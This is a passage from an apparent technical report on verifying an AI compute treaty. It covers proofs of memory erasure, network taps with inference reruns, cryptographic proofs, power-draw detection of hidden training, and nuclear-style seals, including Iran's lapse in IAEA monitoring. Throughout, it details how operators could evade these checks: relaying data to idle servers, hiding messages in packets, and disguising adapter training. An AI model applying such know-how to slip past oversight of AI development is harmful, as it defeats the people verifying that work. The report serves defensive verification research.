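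Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports an attempt in 2026 to bring this method to AI servers. The company, which does engineering work on AI verification, used the graphs from Bursuc and colleagues and a deadline of 1 millisecond for each answer. On the server's main processor it measured 40.9 million hashes per second, so a cheater could compute

$$q = 40.9 \times 10^6 \times 0.001 = 40{,}900$$

hashes before the deadline. The graph's construction only allows $\gamma$ to be a power of two. The next one up is 65,536, and Amodo used that.

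The server spends most of its time computing labels that it then discards. The early labels in a graph are easy to recompute, so they are no use as evidence and are needed only to compute the later ones. Filling 130 GiB of memory from a single graph would leave 4.4 billion usable labels but require 9.1 trillion hashes, which would take more than 61 hours. Amodo instead divided the memory into many small graphs. Each needs far fewer discarded labels per stored label, and the processor can work on several graphs at once.

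The first version of the post had left out part of the requirement that stored labels be hard to recompute, so its wipe times were wrong. The corrected results are:

| Hardware | What Amodo did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer | Ran the wipe | Erased over 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory, and an attached drive |
| Server processor and H200 GPU | Timed hashing and filling | 40.9 million hashes per second on the processor |
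| One 1 TB drive | Filled it with hashes | About 1 hour 35 minutes |
| GB200 tray, without drives | Scaled up from the server | 43 minutes |
| GB200 tray, with 15 TB of drives | Scaled up from the one drive | Over 24 hours |

A GB200 tray is one of the servers in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks. The two figures that matter most for a treaty are both estimates, and the 1-millisecond deadline was an assumption about the network. Amodo had also not yet worked out how long the challenges would take.

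The drive was slow because drives of this kind write quickly only until their fast cache fills. It initially reached its advertised 4,000 MB per second, but dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB per second after about 12 GiB, when the cache was full. Filling fifteen such drives at the same time might take little longer than filling one. Amodo plans to test whether parallel writing helps.

The challenges themselves should be quick. The verifier would need about 7,800 of them to have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a cheater who keeps 1 GB of the example server's HBM free. At a millisecond each, they would take about eight seconds. The verifier also has to compute the correct answers, but only for the small graphs it challenges. With the 1 MB graphs Amodo used for the GPU, that is less than 1% of the work the server does.

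### Where a wipe could leak

A cheater would need to hash only 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's processor to recompute any label in time. A state might manage that with specialised hardware, so the verifier would want either a shorter deadline or a larger $\gamma$, which makes the wipe slower. Amodo expects the real delay inside a data centre to be far below a millisecond, which would leave room to shorten the deadline. Amodo also used a different hash function for each kind of memory, one suited to the main processor and one to the GPU, so that neither processor could easily recompute the other's labels.

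A bigger weakness of the deadline is that the operator could store the labels on an idle server during a wipe and fetch each one when needed. A millisecond is short enough to prevent recomputation, but reading another server's memory takes only one or two microseconds. The verifier would have to disconnect the server being wiped from everything except the probe, wipe all the connected servers at the same time, or shorten the deadline to about a microsecond, which would again require a measurement that nobody has yet demonstrated.

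The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the simple formula implies. The formula assumes a cheater that never guesses and only hashes valid labels. Without that assumption, Bursuc and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which in effect counts each of Amodo's 256-bit labels as about 225 bits. This bound doesn't rule out a cheater who keeps about 12% of the memory free. On the example server, that is about 135 GB of HBM, enough to hold the training state for 8 billion parameters. The gap may come from the proof method rather than any workable attack, and longer labels would narrow it.

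A wipe always misses some memory, because the program doing the wiping takes up memory itself. Ordinary operating systems make this worse by hiding the physical memory from programs and moving their data to disk when space runs short. Amodo built its eraser into a stripped-down version of Linux that the Raspberry Pi loaded over the network, and mistakes about which memory was safe to erase crashed the machine. The company thinks it can keep the unwiped total below 1 GiB, although it has not yet dealt fully with the GPU drivers.

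A gigabyte is tiny compared with a frontier model, but it could hold the 42-million-parameter adapter and its optimizer state, so a wipe that misses a gigabyte might not interrupt that training at all. Network switches also have memory, which Amodo does not yet know how to wipe, and solid-state drives contain spare flash that the host can't normally address. The verifier also needs to know how much memory there is. If an inspector believes that a server has 1 TB of ordinary memory but the operator has installed 2 TB, the inspector will learn little from filling 1 TB.

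### Wipe, reload and serve

Put together, the steps would form a cycle:

1. The operator finishes or moves the users' requests and stops the service.
2. The operator cuts the server's links to other machines, apart from the verifier's.
3. The verifier sends a seed, and the server fills its memory with labels.
4. The verifier challenges random locations until it is satisfied.
5. The server loads approved software, then weights that match the allowlist.
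6. The operator reconnects the server and resumes the service.

Sending the random data over the network would be quicker than generating it on a single server. At 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for data-centre links, sending 1,128 GB takes 23 seconds. The verifier could generate the stream from a secret key instead of storing it. But a thousand servers sharing one such link would need more than six hours, and Amodo estimates two to three hours for the 500 TB of memory and storage in a rack. The verifier would have to use either many links and machines or the slower method of having each server generate its own data.

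Reloading is fast by comparison. The 700 GB of weights would cross the same link in 14 seconds, and the serving program might then need a few minutes to start. If the wipe took 43 minutes, the server would be offline for about 47 minutes. A weekly wipe would therefore keep it offline 0.5% of the time, and a daily wipe 3.3%. Wiping the drives as well would raise the weekly figure to at least 14%, so it would make sense to remove the drives from inference servers and load everything from a separate, read-only store that the verifier has checked. Amodo lists this kind of separation among the ideas it wants to explore.

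Turning the server off might achieve much of the same result, since HBM and ordinary memory lose their contents within minutes without power. Inspectors would have to make sure that no hidden battery was powering part of the machine, and drives would keep their data. Still, for a server without drives, sending an inspector with access to the power supply could be easier than 43 minutes of hashing. The erasure proof is more useful when the verifier wants to work remotely or doesn't trust what it can see of the wiring.

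Operators would want to wipe a few servers at a time so that customers noticed nothing. But if the servers can still exchange data before and after each wipe, an operator could move the full 428 GB of training state from one server to another in less than nine seconds, then move it back after the wipe. To prevent this, the verifier would have to wipe every connected server at once, or check that nothing returns over the network except approved software, approved weights and users' requests.

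## Network taps, recomputed outputs and power measurements

A record of everything that enters and leaves a server would help police memory wipes. It would also let the verifier rerun some of the users' requests on the declared model and check that the answers match, without reading the server's memory. Cankaya builds a verification system around this idea and treats memory challenges as optional. Other researchers look for hidden training by measuring the current a GPU draws, which reveals even less about the operator's data.

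### One request, from the tap to the rerun

Cankaya's design divides a data centre into groups of servers, each with perhaps a few hundred accelerators. A group can communicate with the outside world only over links that have a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. Suppose a user asks the 700-billion-weight model a question and gets an answer of 120 tokens:

1. The request enters the group, and the answer leaves over the same link, mixed with file transfers, remote logins and other customers' traffic.
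2. The tap hashes the traffic a fixed number of packets at a time. It doesn't try to work out where one answer ends and the next begins, which keeps it simple and hard to attack.
3. An optical splitter sends the hashes to both sides, and both store them. The operator compares them with its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap sends out nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes cover which requests.
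5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
6. The operator delivers the matching traffic to a guarded room on site, along with the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
7. Computers in the room check the traffic against the stored hashes, rerun the declared model on the request and compare the result with the answer the user received.
8. The room releases a minimal verdict, which by default is just the list of hashes it checked.

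If the tap hashes 150 packets at a time, with one token per packet, and a 120-token answer is followed by a 70-token one, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator would then have to bring both requests to the room.

The room contains three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three must agree before a verdict leaves the room, so the prover and verifier don't need a chip they both trust. Each party can use ordinary GPUs for the heavy computation. A small trusted processor gives the GPU the request but withholds the operator's answer, so a compromised GPU can't simply return the expected result.

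An operator that cannot produce traffic that matches a stored hash has failed the check outright. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause might be a technical fault, a mistake in the recorded settings or a different model. Cankaya leaves open how the parties should investigate.

The number of reruns doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, rerunning 3,200 chosen at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

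### Why a matching answer is evidence of use

Rerunning a request on the declared weights can show whether the declared model answered it, which a weight hash can't, because the rerun is checked against the answer the user received. If the rerun produces the same 120 tokens, the declared model almost certainly generated the original answer. Another model might produce the same short, obvious answer, but it is very unlikely to match hundreds of long ones word for word.

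Reruns can also reveal an unapproved adapter or a trained prefix in the KV cache, both of which a hash of the base weights misses. Either might leave some answers unchanged but would still change the model's intermediate results, so Cankaya suggests that the operator could also record some of those results.

A match does not show which machine did the work. The operator could run the declared model elsewhere and pass its answers through the monitored servers, whose GPUs would then be free to train. But those answers would have to enter through a tap, and the operator would have to explain why text arrived just before the same text went out. The operator could more easily have half the servers in a group answer all the group's requests while the other half trained. To catch that, the verifier would have to compare the work listed in the manifest with the whole group's capacity.

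### The tap and its storage

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed design for such a tap. The tap would sit where traffic enters and leaves the data centre, just inside the point where the operator decrypts that traffic.

Ordinary network packets have room for hidden messages, so the device must do more than copy and hash the traffic. For example, the sender can usually choose a connection's port number. A sender making 1,000 requests a second could pass about 10 MB a day by choosing port 5000 or 5001 for each one, without changing the text of any request. The device therefore replaces such fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to each number and commit to their contributions in advance, so neither can control the result. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule,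 because their timing could carry a message too.

The storage estimate assumes 100,000 Hopper GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. In the usual streaming format, a single token travels in about 200 bytes of labels and punctuation. In a year, the operator would have to keep

$$10^5 \times 2{,}000 \times 200 \times 3.15 \times 10^7 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{18}$$

bytes, or 1,260 PB. The verifier would store a 32-byte hash for each token, which comes to 200 PB. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

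Both figures are deliberately pessimistic. If the tap hashed 150 packets at a time, the hashes would take up only 1.3 PB. If the operator stored each token as a four-byte number and rebuilt the labels when needed, it would have to keep about 25 PB. Hashing larger groups of packets also protects users' privacy. A model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier who received a separate hash for each token in an answer might be able to hash every possible token in advance and read the answer. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

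Nobody has built the complete device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. Similar parts are already in use. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for instance, has used 60 devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic.

The tap monitors traffic at the edge of a group, not on the links between its GPUs, so it would not detect a training job whose data and results stayed inside. But it would make spreading the job over several groups hard, because they would have to exchange large amounts of data through their taps. A group of 300 H200s, working at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume in the draft treaty, could still reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about nine hours and $10^{24}$ in 39 days. The operator would then have to get the trained model out of the group, or use it inside without any rerun revealing it.

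### Why reruns can differ

A rerun with the same weights doesn't always give the same output. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

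A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at once, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the sum. That order depends on the type of GPU, the software, how the operator has split the model and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

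Most of this variation is repeatable. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports measurements on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU, changing the batch size changed the numbers by around 0.0001, but repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. With one kind of 8-bit quantization, the change was up to 0.03 because the rounding depended on the other inputs in the batch.

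An operator could therefore make exact reruns possible by recording the conditions. Cankaya lists five:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the quantized form that the operator serves
- how the operator has split the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes while the service is running. If the model generates text by random sampling, the operator also has to record the random seed.

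The evidence that this works comes from Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). Two popular programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, gave exactly repeatable results without the special settings that slow serving. The exception was software in which parallel tasks add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, so the guarded room would not need the same hardware as the operator.

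He has demonstrated exact replay on a model with 4 billion weights, far fewer than 700 billion, and has not tried to make the program fast. It may not need to be very fast. If 3,200 answers have 500 tokens each, they contain 1.6 million tokens in total. One eight-GPU server could generate that many in 100 seconds at the speed assumed in the storage estimate, so a method 100 times slower would take less than three hours.

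Serving software can also avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has released code that does this for its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed. This is encouraging because V4 is a large model in commercial use, but an independent measurement of the slowdown would be useful.

Exact reruns could reveal undeclared requests as well as which model answered. If an operator slipped an undeclared request into a batch, the batch size would change, and the rounding errors in the last digits of the intermediate results would probably change too. Cankaya proposes using these errors as a signature of the hardware and software that did the work. The text of an answer would rarely show the difference, so the operator would also have to commit to some of the intermediate results.

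### Checks that allow small differences

Until exact reruns work at full scale, the verifier can use a test that tolerates ordinary rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats a mismatch as either harmless noise from an operator who followed the agreed settings or the result of a change the operator made, such as to the model, the quantization or the way the model picks words. The verifier runs the declared model over the request and the answer together, which is much quicker than generating the answer again, and then scores how far the answer departs from what the model would have produced.

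*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the operator saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. Unlike an ordinary hash, it lets the verifier recognise results that are nearly the same. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. For the 100,000-GPU data centre, the fingerprints would add about 51 PB of data a year.

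A perfect score in an experiment doesn't show how rare errors would be under a treaty. Suppose a test wrongly rejects one honest answer in 10,000. At 3,200 checks a day, the verifier would have to investigate a false alarm about every three days. If the verifier loosened the test to avoid this, an operator might be able to change the weights slightly without being detected.

Any tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even a strict test with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would leave about 0.1 bits per token for such messages. This is a strong reason to aim for exact reruns, even though a statistical test is probably enough to catch an operator who has swapped the whole model.

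### What cryptographic proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a committed model produced an answer without revealing the weights, so the verifier would not need a guarded room or its own copy of the model. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a GPU took nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Proving is slow partly because GPUs get their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proof systems use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The operator also has to account for every intermediate value.

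Random sampling makes this more practical. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that sets aside 100 of them for proofs. At the published speed, those 100 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. However, the model in this example is 54 times larger than the one used to measure that speed. If proving time grew with the square root of the model's size, as it did for the smaller models, each proof would take about seven times as long.

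The operator can also save time by proving only part of each calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide a model into chunks and have the operator commit to the values that pass between them. Chunks are then drawn at random for the operator to prove. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all of them.

Their largest test used Llama 2 70B, divided into 163 chunks. The prover computed proofs for five chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds (about 21 minutes), and the verifier checked the proofs in 46 seconds without access to the weights. The proving time excludes running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires, which took 97.4% of the total time. Including that step, the test took around 13 hours for a sequence of at most eight tokens.

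Checking three of the 161 chunks at random has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of catching a single false chunk. Detection is much more likely for the changes that matter under a halt. An adapter that alters the attention calculation in all 80 layers would make about 80 chunks false, and three random picks would catch at least one of them 87.5% of the time. Replacing the whole model would make nearly every chunk false.

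The verifier has to make the draw after the operator has committed. If the operator could work out the draw from its own commitment, it could keep trying new commitments until the draw missed the false chunks. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

A bigger obstacle is that the proof applies to a whole-number version of the model, not the one that ordinary serving software runs. Even after Lim and Yong improved the conversion, the two versions of their smaller model chose the same next token only about 85% of the time. An operator would therefore have to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to cover the answers users receive. The prototype also doesn't keep the weights secret. For now, reruns in a guarded room are far more practical.

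### Looking for training in the power supply

Reruns only test the work that an operator has declared. To find work missing from the manifest, the verifier needs a measurement that responds to everything the GPU does. Power draw does this because every calculation uses electricity. Training also has a distinctive power pattern, with a brief dip at each weight update because the update spends most of its time moving data rather than calculating.

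Three experiments in 2026 tested whether a verifier could recognise this.

| | Chip telemetry | Current, trained classifier | Current, comparison with declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
| Hardware | Nine types of GPU | One H200 | One H200 |
| Measurement | Nine counters, once a second | 10 million readings a second | About 200,000 readings a second |
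| Workloads | Training and other work | 17 language models, 25 non-AI workloads | One small language model, non-AI workloads |
| Main result | 98% accuracy | 97% accuracy | Found all 188 hidden episodes |
| Hardest disguise | 43% detected | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an extra rule | Not tested |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the GPU or reveal any weights or data. But the operator's software collects them, so a dishonest operator could replay readings recorded during honest serving.

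In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a sensor around the GPU's power cables. They recorded 930 five-second samples and taught a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. The classifier was 97% accurate on language models it had not been trained on.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. When trained on examples of the other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, training a small adapter amid a large amount of inference, between 48% and 88% of the time. This rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that checks for the dip during an update. They set the rule so that it did not misclassify any of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings. The disguises slowed the operator's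 training by between 28% and 69%.

A classifier may still fail on a disguise its designers didn't think of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson instead tested recording the declared work and raising an alarm at anything that looks different. The recordings covered 23.4 hours of a 168-million-parameter model serving, idling and training.

On the main test day, the GPU switched between serving and 188 short episodes of training, each lasting five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected every episode, usually within about three seconds. It also flagged every sample in which training ran as a second process alongside the declared service, although those samples came from the data used to develop the method.

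The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes, which is too short a period to rule out a rate of several an hour when the GPU is busy. Even at one every 8.8 hours per GPU, a data centre with 8,000 GPUs would produce about 900 false alarms an hour. Because a large training run needs many GPUs, the verifier could respond only when many GPUs triggered alarms at once, but nobody has tested this.

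### Recording honest work honestly

Kimpson's method depends on recordings of declared work, which are made while the operator controls the GPU. The monitor uses some of these recordings to set its alarm threshold. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used for the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training, and no alarm revealed the problem. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove that a server is running only declared work. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and then run some known training to check that the monitor still detects it. A verified memory wipe just before the recordings would help, because the server would then contain only approved software.

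Ordinary changes in the service could cause false alarms. When Kimpson left the processing of users' prompts out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it as suspicious. With recordings from only a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of serving on other days. A data centre that serves 50 models and switches between them all day would need a large library of recordings, and each software update might make part of it obsolete.

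An alarm also does not prove that anyone trained a model. The monitor reacted just as strongly to undeclared scientific computing and to a run that calculated updates but discarded them. Under a treaty, an alarm would have to start an investigation rather than count as a violation by itself.

Rerunning the declared work in the guarded room could make power measurements more useful, because the verifier could then estimate how much computing the work needed and how much electricity it should have used. Any large excess would need an explanation. This would also address the group in which half the servers answer requests while the rest train, because the training servers would draw far more current than the manifest could account for.

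### What this adds to a weight hash

| Claim | Taps and reruns | Power measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Indirect: the declared weights are probably somewhere in the tapped group | None |
| Constancy | Only for the moments when a sampled answer was produced | Weak: may show training, but not which weights changed |
| Use | Strong | Weak: the activity looks like the declared service |
| Completeness | Partial: limits what can leave a group | Promising on one GPU, untested on clusters |

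If rerunning a random sample of queries shows that the declared model produced nearly all the answers, it matters little whether the operator briefly moved the model's weights between answers, except that the operator might have used the gap for training. A weight hash can't rule out that training either.

The computers in the guarded room would still need to hash the weights and compare the result with the allowlist, to confirm that they are rerunning an approved model. The parties would then rely on their own equipment instead of a report from the operator's GPU. However, the operator would have to bring its weights into a room that contains the verifier's hardware, which some companies and governments may find harder to accept than sending out a hash.

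Small training jobs remain the hardest to exclude. Cankaya thinks defences against radio, power-line and other hidden channels could keep secret communication below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, the example model's 700 GB of weights would take 177 years to send, but an 84 MB adapter would take eight days. Adapter training was also the hardest workload to recognise from power measurements when the operator disguised it.

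## IAEA seals and continuity of knowledge

A network tap or current sensor is only useful if it is still in the right place when the inspectors return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with this problem for decades. It cannot post someone beside every drum of uranium, so its inspectors measure the material once, seal the drum and often point a camera at it. As long as the record stays unbroken, they can rely on the first measurement.

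### How a seal saves a measurement

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines containment as the structures, containers or equipment that prevent anyone from accessing or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means collecting information by inspectors' observation or by recording devices. Both help maintain continuity of knowledge, which means the agency can vouch for an item's identity and integrity even for periods when no inspector was there.

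This can save a lot of work. Suppose a store holds 200 drums with 5 kg of uranium in each, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 25 kg. Someone would have to empty at least five drums to take that much. The glossary gives the number of drums to measure as

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of drums, $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the loss, and $D$ is the number of drums that someone would have to empty. With $N$ = 200, $\beta$ = 0.1 and $D$ = 5, inspectors would have to measure 74 drums. If someone took a little from every drum instead, they would also need more precise instruments. Intact seals let them skip much of this.

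Someone could leave the seal intact and cut through the bottom of the drum, so the glossary requires inspectors to examine the container and the seal's attachment as well as the seal. The agency also needs the state's consent. *Containment and Surveillance* lists the articles of a safeguards agreement that let the IAEA apply seals and install cameras, but only if it and the state have agreed on the details beforehand.

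### Four seals

The oldest seal still in use is a copper and brass cap about the size of a coin. As the IAEA's *Small device big effect* explains, the inspector threads a wire around the item and snaps the cap shut over the ends. The inside of the cap has unique markings. At the next visit, an inspector looks for damage to the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal to Vienna, where staff check that it is the original. An older IAEA page puts the number of these seals at over 15,000 a year.

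The COBRA seal uses a cable containing many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the cable makes a unique pattern. The inspector photographs the pattern when installing the seal and again at each check. The IAEA has used about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually together with metal caps.

The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) is an active seal, meaning it contains a battery and a circuit. It continuously monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs every opening and closing. Inspectors can read the log on site or, where the state agrees, remotely. Around 2006, the IAEA used about 2,000 active seals a year.

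The newest type, the field verifiable passive seal, has no electronics, but inspectors can check it on the spot with a handheld reader. In 2022 the IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal caps with it. The IAEA verified 26,000 seals of all types in 2023 and maintained 1,376 cameras.

### Why one seal is not enough

A seal can show that someone opened a container, but it can't prevent the opening, and inspectors can miss the evidence. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years attacking many kinds of seals and found that one person with simple tools could defeat most of them quickly. They also found that better training and small changes to inspection often made the attacks much easier to detect.

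The IAEA assesses equipment for weaknesses before approving it, sometimes with outside experts. But a design becomes riskier with age because attackers have longer to study it, and the metal cap seal dates from the 1960s.

When material is difficult to remeasure, the agency normally combines two measures, such as a seal and a camera. If a state has a 10% chance of opening the seal unnoticed and an independent 10% chance of fooling the camera, it has a 1% chance of doing both. A second seal of the same design would add little, because someone who had learned to open one could open the other.

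### Iran, where the record broke

The IAEA first lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and later about the country's uranium.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, IAEA cameras watched the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency access to the workshops and the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants, so they still knew roughly how much uranium Iran had, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges it was making.

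The second break came in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency stopped inspections and withdrew its inspectors. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026.

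The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, which dates from the day the first attacks began. The estimate was 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran provided and past operating records.

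By June 2026, the agency could no longer state:

- how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form, or where
- whether Iran had stopped enriching
- how many centrifuges Iran had
- whether all the declared material was still in peaceful use

Satellite images were a poor substitute for inspections. They showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran had declared.

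Little had changed by November. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as writing that the agency still could not conclude that no material had been diverted, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted some. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility since the latest attacks. That same month, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

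To re-establish a baseline, the IAEA needs Iran to report on the damaged facilities and the material they held, provide current design information, and let inspectors in to check both. The inspectors would then have to find the uranium, measure it, and compare the total with the June 2025 estimate. A shortfall would not prove cheating, because some of the uranium may be buried or lost.

They would also have to find out how much uranium Iran had enriched in the meantime. The earlier break would make this harder, because measuring the known stockpile could not rule out a second one made with uncounted centrifuges.

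Iran refuses partly for security reasons. It has accused the US and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. In a joint statement with Russia and China in November, it said inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended and it received guarantees (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). A government might have similar fears about giving a rival a list of its data centres and the chips inside them.

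### The same procedure for a server

Applied to the example server, the nuclear procedure might work as follows:

1. Inspectors record the serial numbers of the server and its eight GPUs, supervise a memory wipe, and watch the approved weights load. A device they trust computes the baseline hash.
2. They seal the lid, the unused ports and the connectors of the network and power cables. They also seal the housings of the network tap and current sensor.
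3. Cameras watch the racks, and the monitoring equipment requests new hashes at random times.
4. When a part fails, the operator announces the repair. Inspectors watch it, then repeat the wipe, the hash and the sealing.
5. If a seal breaks or a camera fails without explanation, the operator disconnects the server until inspectors have checked it.

The last step has a precedent: according to the glossary, the IAEA can seal unverified material to "freeze" it until someone can measure it. The glossary also describes a system that could speed up the fourth step. At some nuclear facilities, software compares the events an operator declares with those the agency's equipment records, and signals when the operator can proceed with an irreversible action, such as welding a fuel canister shut. A data centre could similarly keep a repaired server off the network until the declared repair, the camera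 footage and the new hash all agreed.

Sealing every server in a large data centre would be a burden. With ten seals on each server, a data centre with 1,000 servers would need 10,000 seals, more than a third of the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. If technicians had to open each server twice a year, they would open five or six a day. The verifier would need inspectors living nearby or electronic seals that can be read remotely.

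Sealing whole racks would require fewer seals. If each rack held four servers, sealing the front and back doors of 250 racks would take 500 seals. But every repair would then interrupt the record for four servers instead of one.

### Why weights are different from uranium

Nuclear inspectors use seals largely to avoid measuring the material again. This reason barely applies to weights, because even a slow management processor could hash a GPU's whole shard in a minute and a half, so a verifier could easily check every server daily. The hash is also exact, whereas uranium measurements have errors that a state could use to hide a small theft.

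But matching weights are much weaker evidence than a full drum:

| | Uranium in a sealed drum | Weights in a sealed server |
|---|---|---|
| Taking some away | Leaves less in the drum | Copying leaves the original unchanged |
| Changing the contents | Requires access to the drum | Possible over the network with the seals intact |
| Checking again | Slow, with some measurement error | Fast and exact |
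| Checking after a gap | Shows whether material is missing | Shows that the approved weights are there now, but not what ran during the gap |

The last row shows the most serious difference. If someone removes uranium while the camera is off, the drum will still be short when inspectors return, but an operator who trains a new model during a similar gap can copy it elsewhere and reload the approved weights, so the new hash will match the baseline.

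According to the glossary, a problem with a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and inspectors ultimately settle the question by verifying the material. Hashing the weights again would not settle the equivalent question for a server. The verifier would need other evidence from the gap in monitoring, such as recordings from a tap or power sensor that kept working.

In this respect, a GPU is more like a centrifuge than a drum of uranium. GPUs and centrifuges are both used to make something, so counting them or checking their condition after a gap in monitoring doesn't show what they produced. The verifier would have to look for the product, and a trained model is much easier to hide than uranium.

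The length of a gap in the record also matters. A thousand example servers would take about 35 hours to reach the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, so they could reach it during a weekend without records. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months. In that time, the same servers could have reached the limit about 350 times.

### What seals could protect in a data centre

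Seals would be most useful for protecting the monitoring equipment. A seal on a network cable helps show that all the traffic still goes through the tap. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the verifier's current probe. A seal or a camera could support that assumption. Otherwise, the operator could hide training by moving the probe to another GPU's cable, without changing any software.

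Sealing the server's lid would also help against the cheap interposer attacks on its memory, but not if the operator had already copied a key or altered the chips.

According to the glossary, if someone compromises a security-critical part of a device, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the device's data or use them to draw conclusions. If a verifier found a broken seal on a signing device, it could apply the same rule by rejecting every hash the device had signed since the last successful inspection.

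AI governance researchers generally treat seals as a supporting measure. Cankaya relies mainly on continuous monitoring of the site and does not want seals to be the only defence against tampering. Inspectors would check only a random sample of any seals used. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to design and manufacture tamper-proof server enclosures.

A broken seal would also be hard to interpret, because a technician might have damaged it by accident. Cankaya raises the same problem for failed hash checks. If the parties always accept innocent explanations, cheating becomes safer, but if they treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. He wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate, with the operator disclosing more at each stage. He also asks what they could learn from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections.

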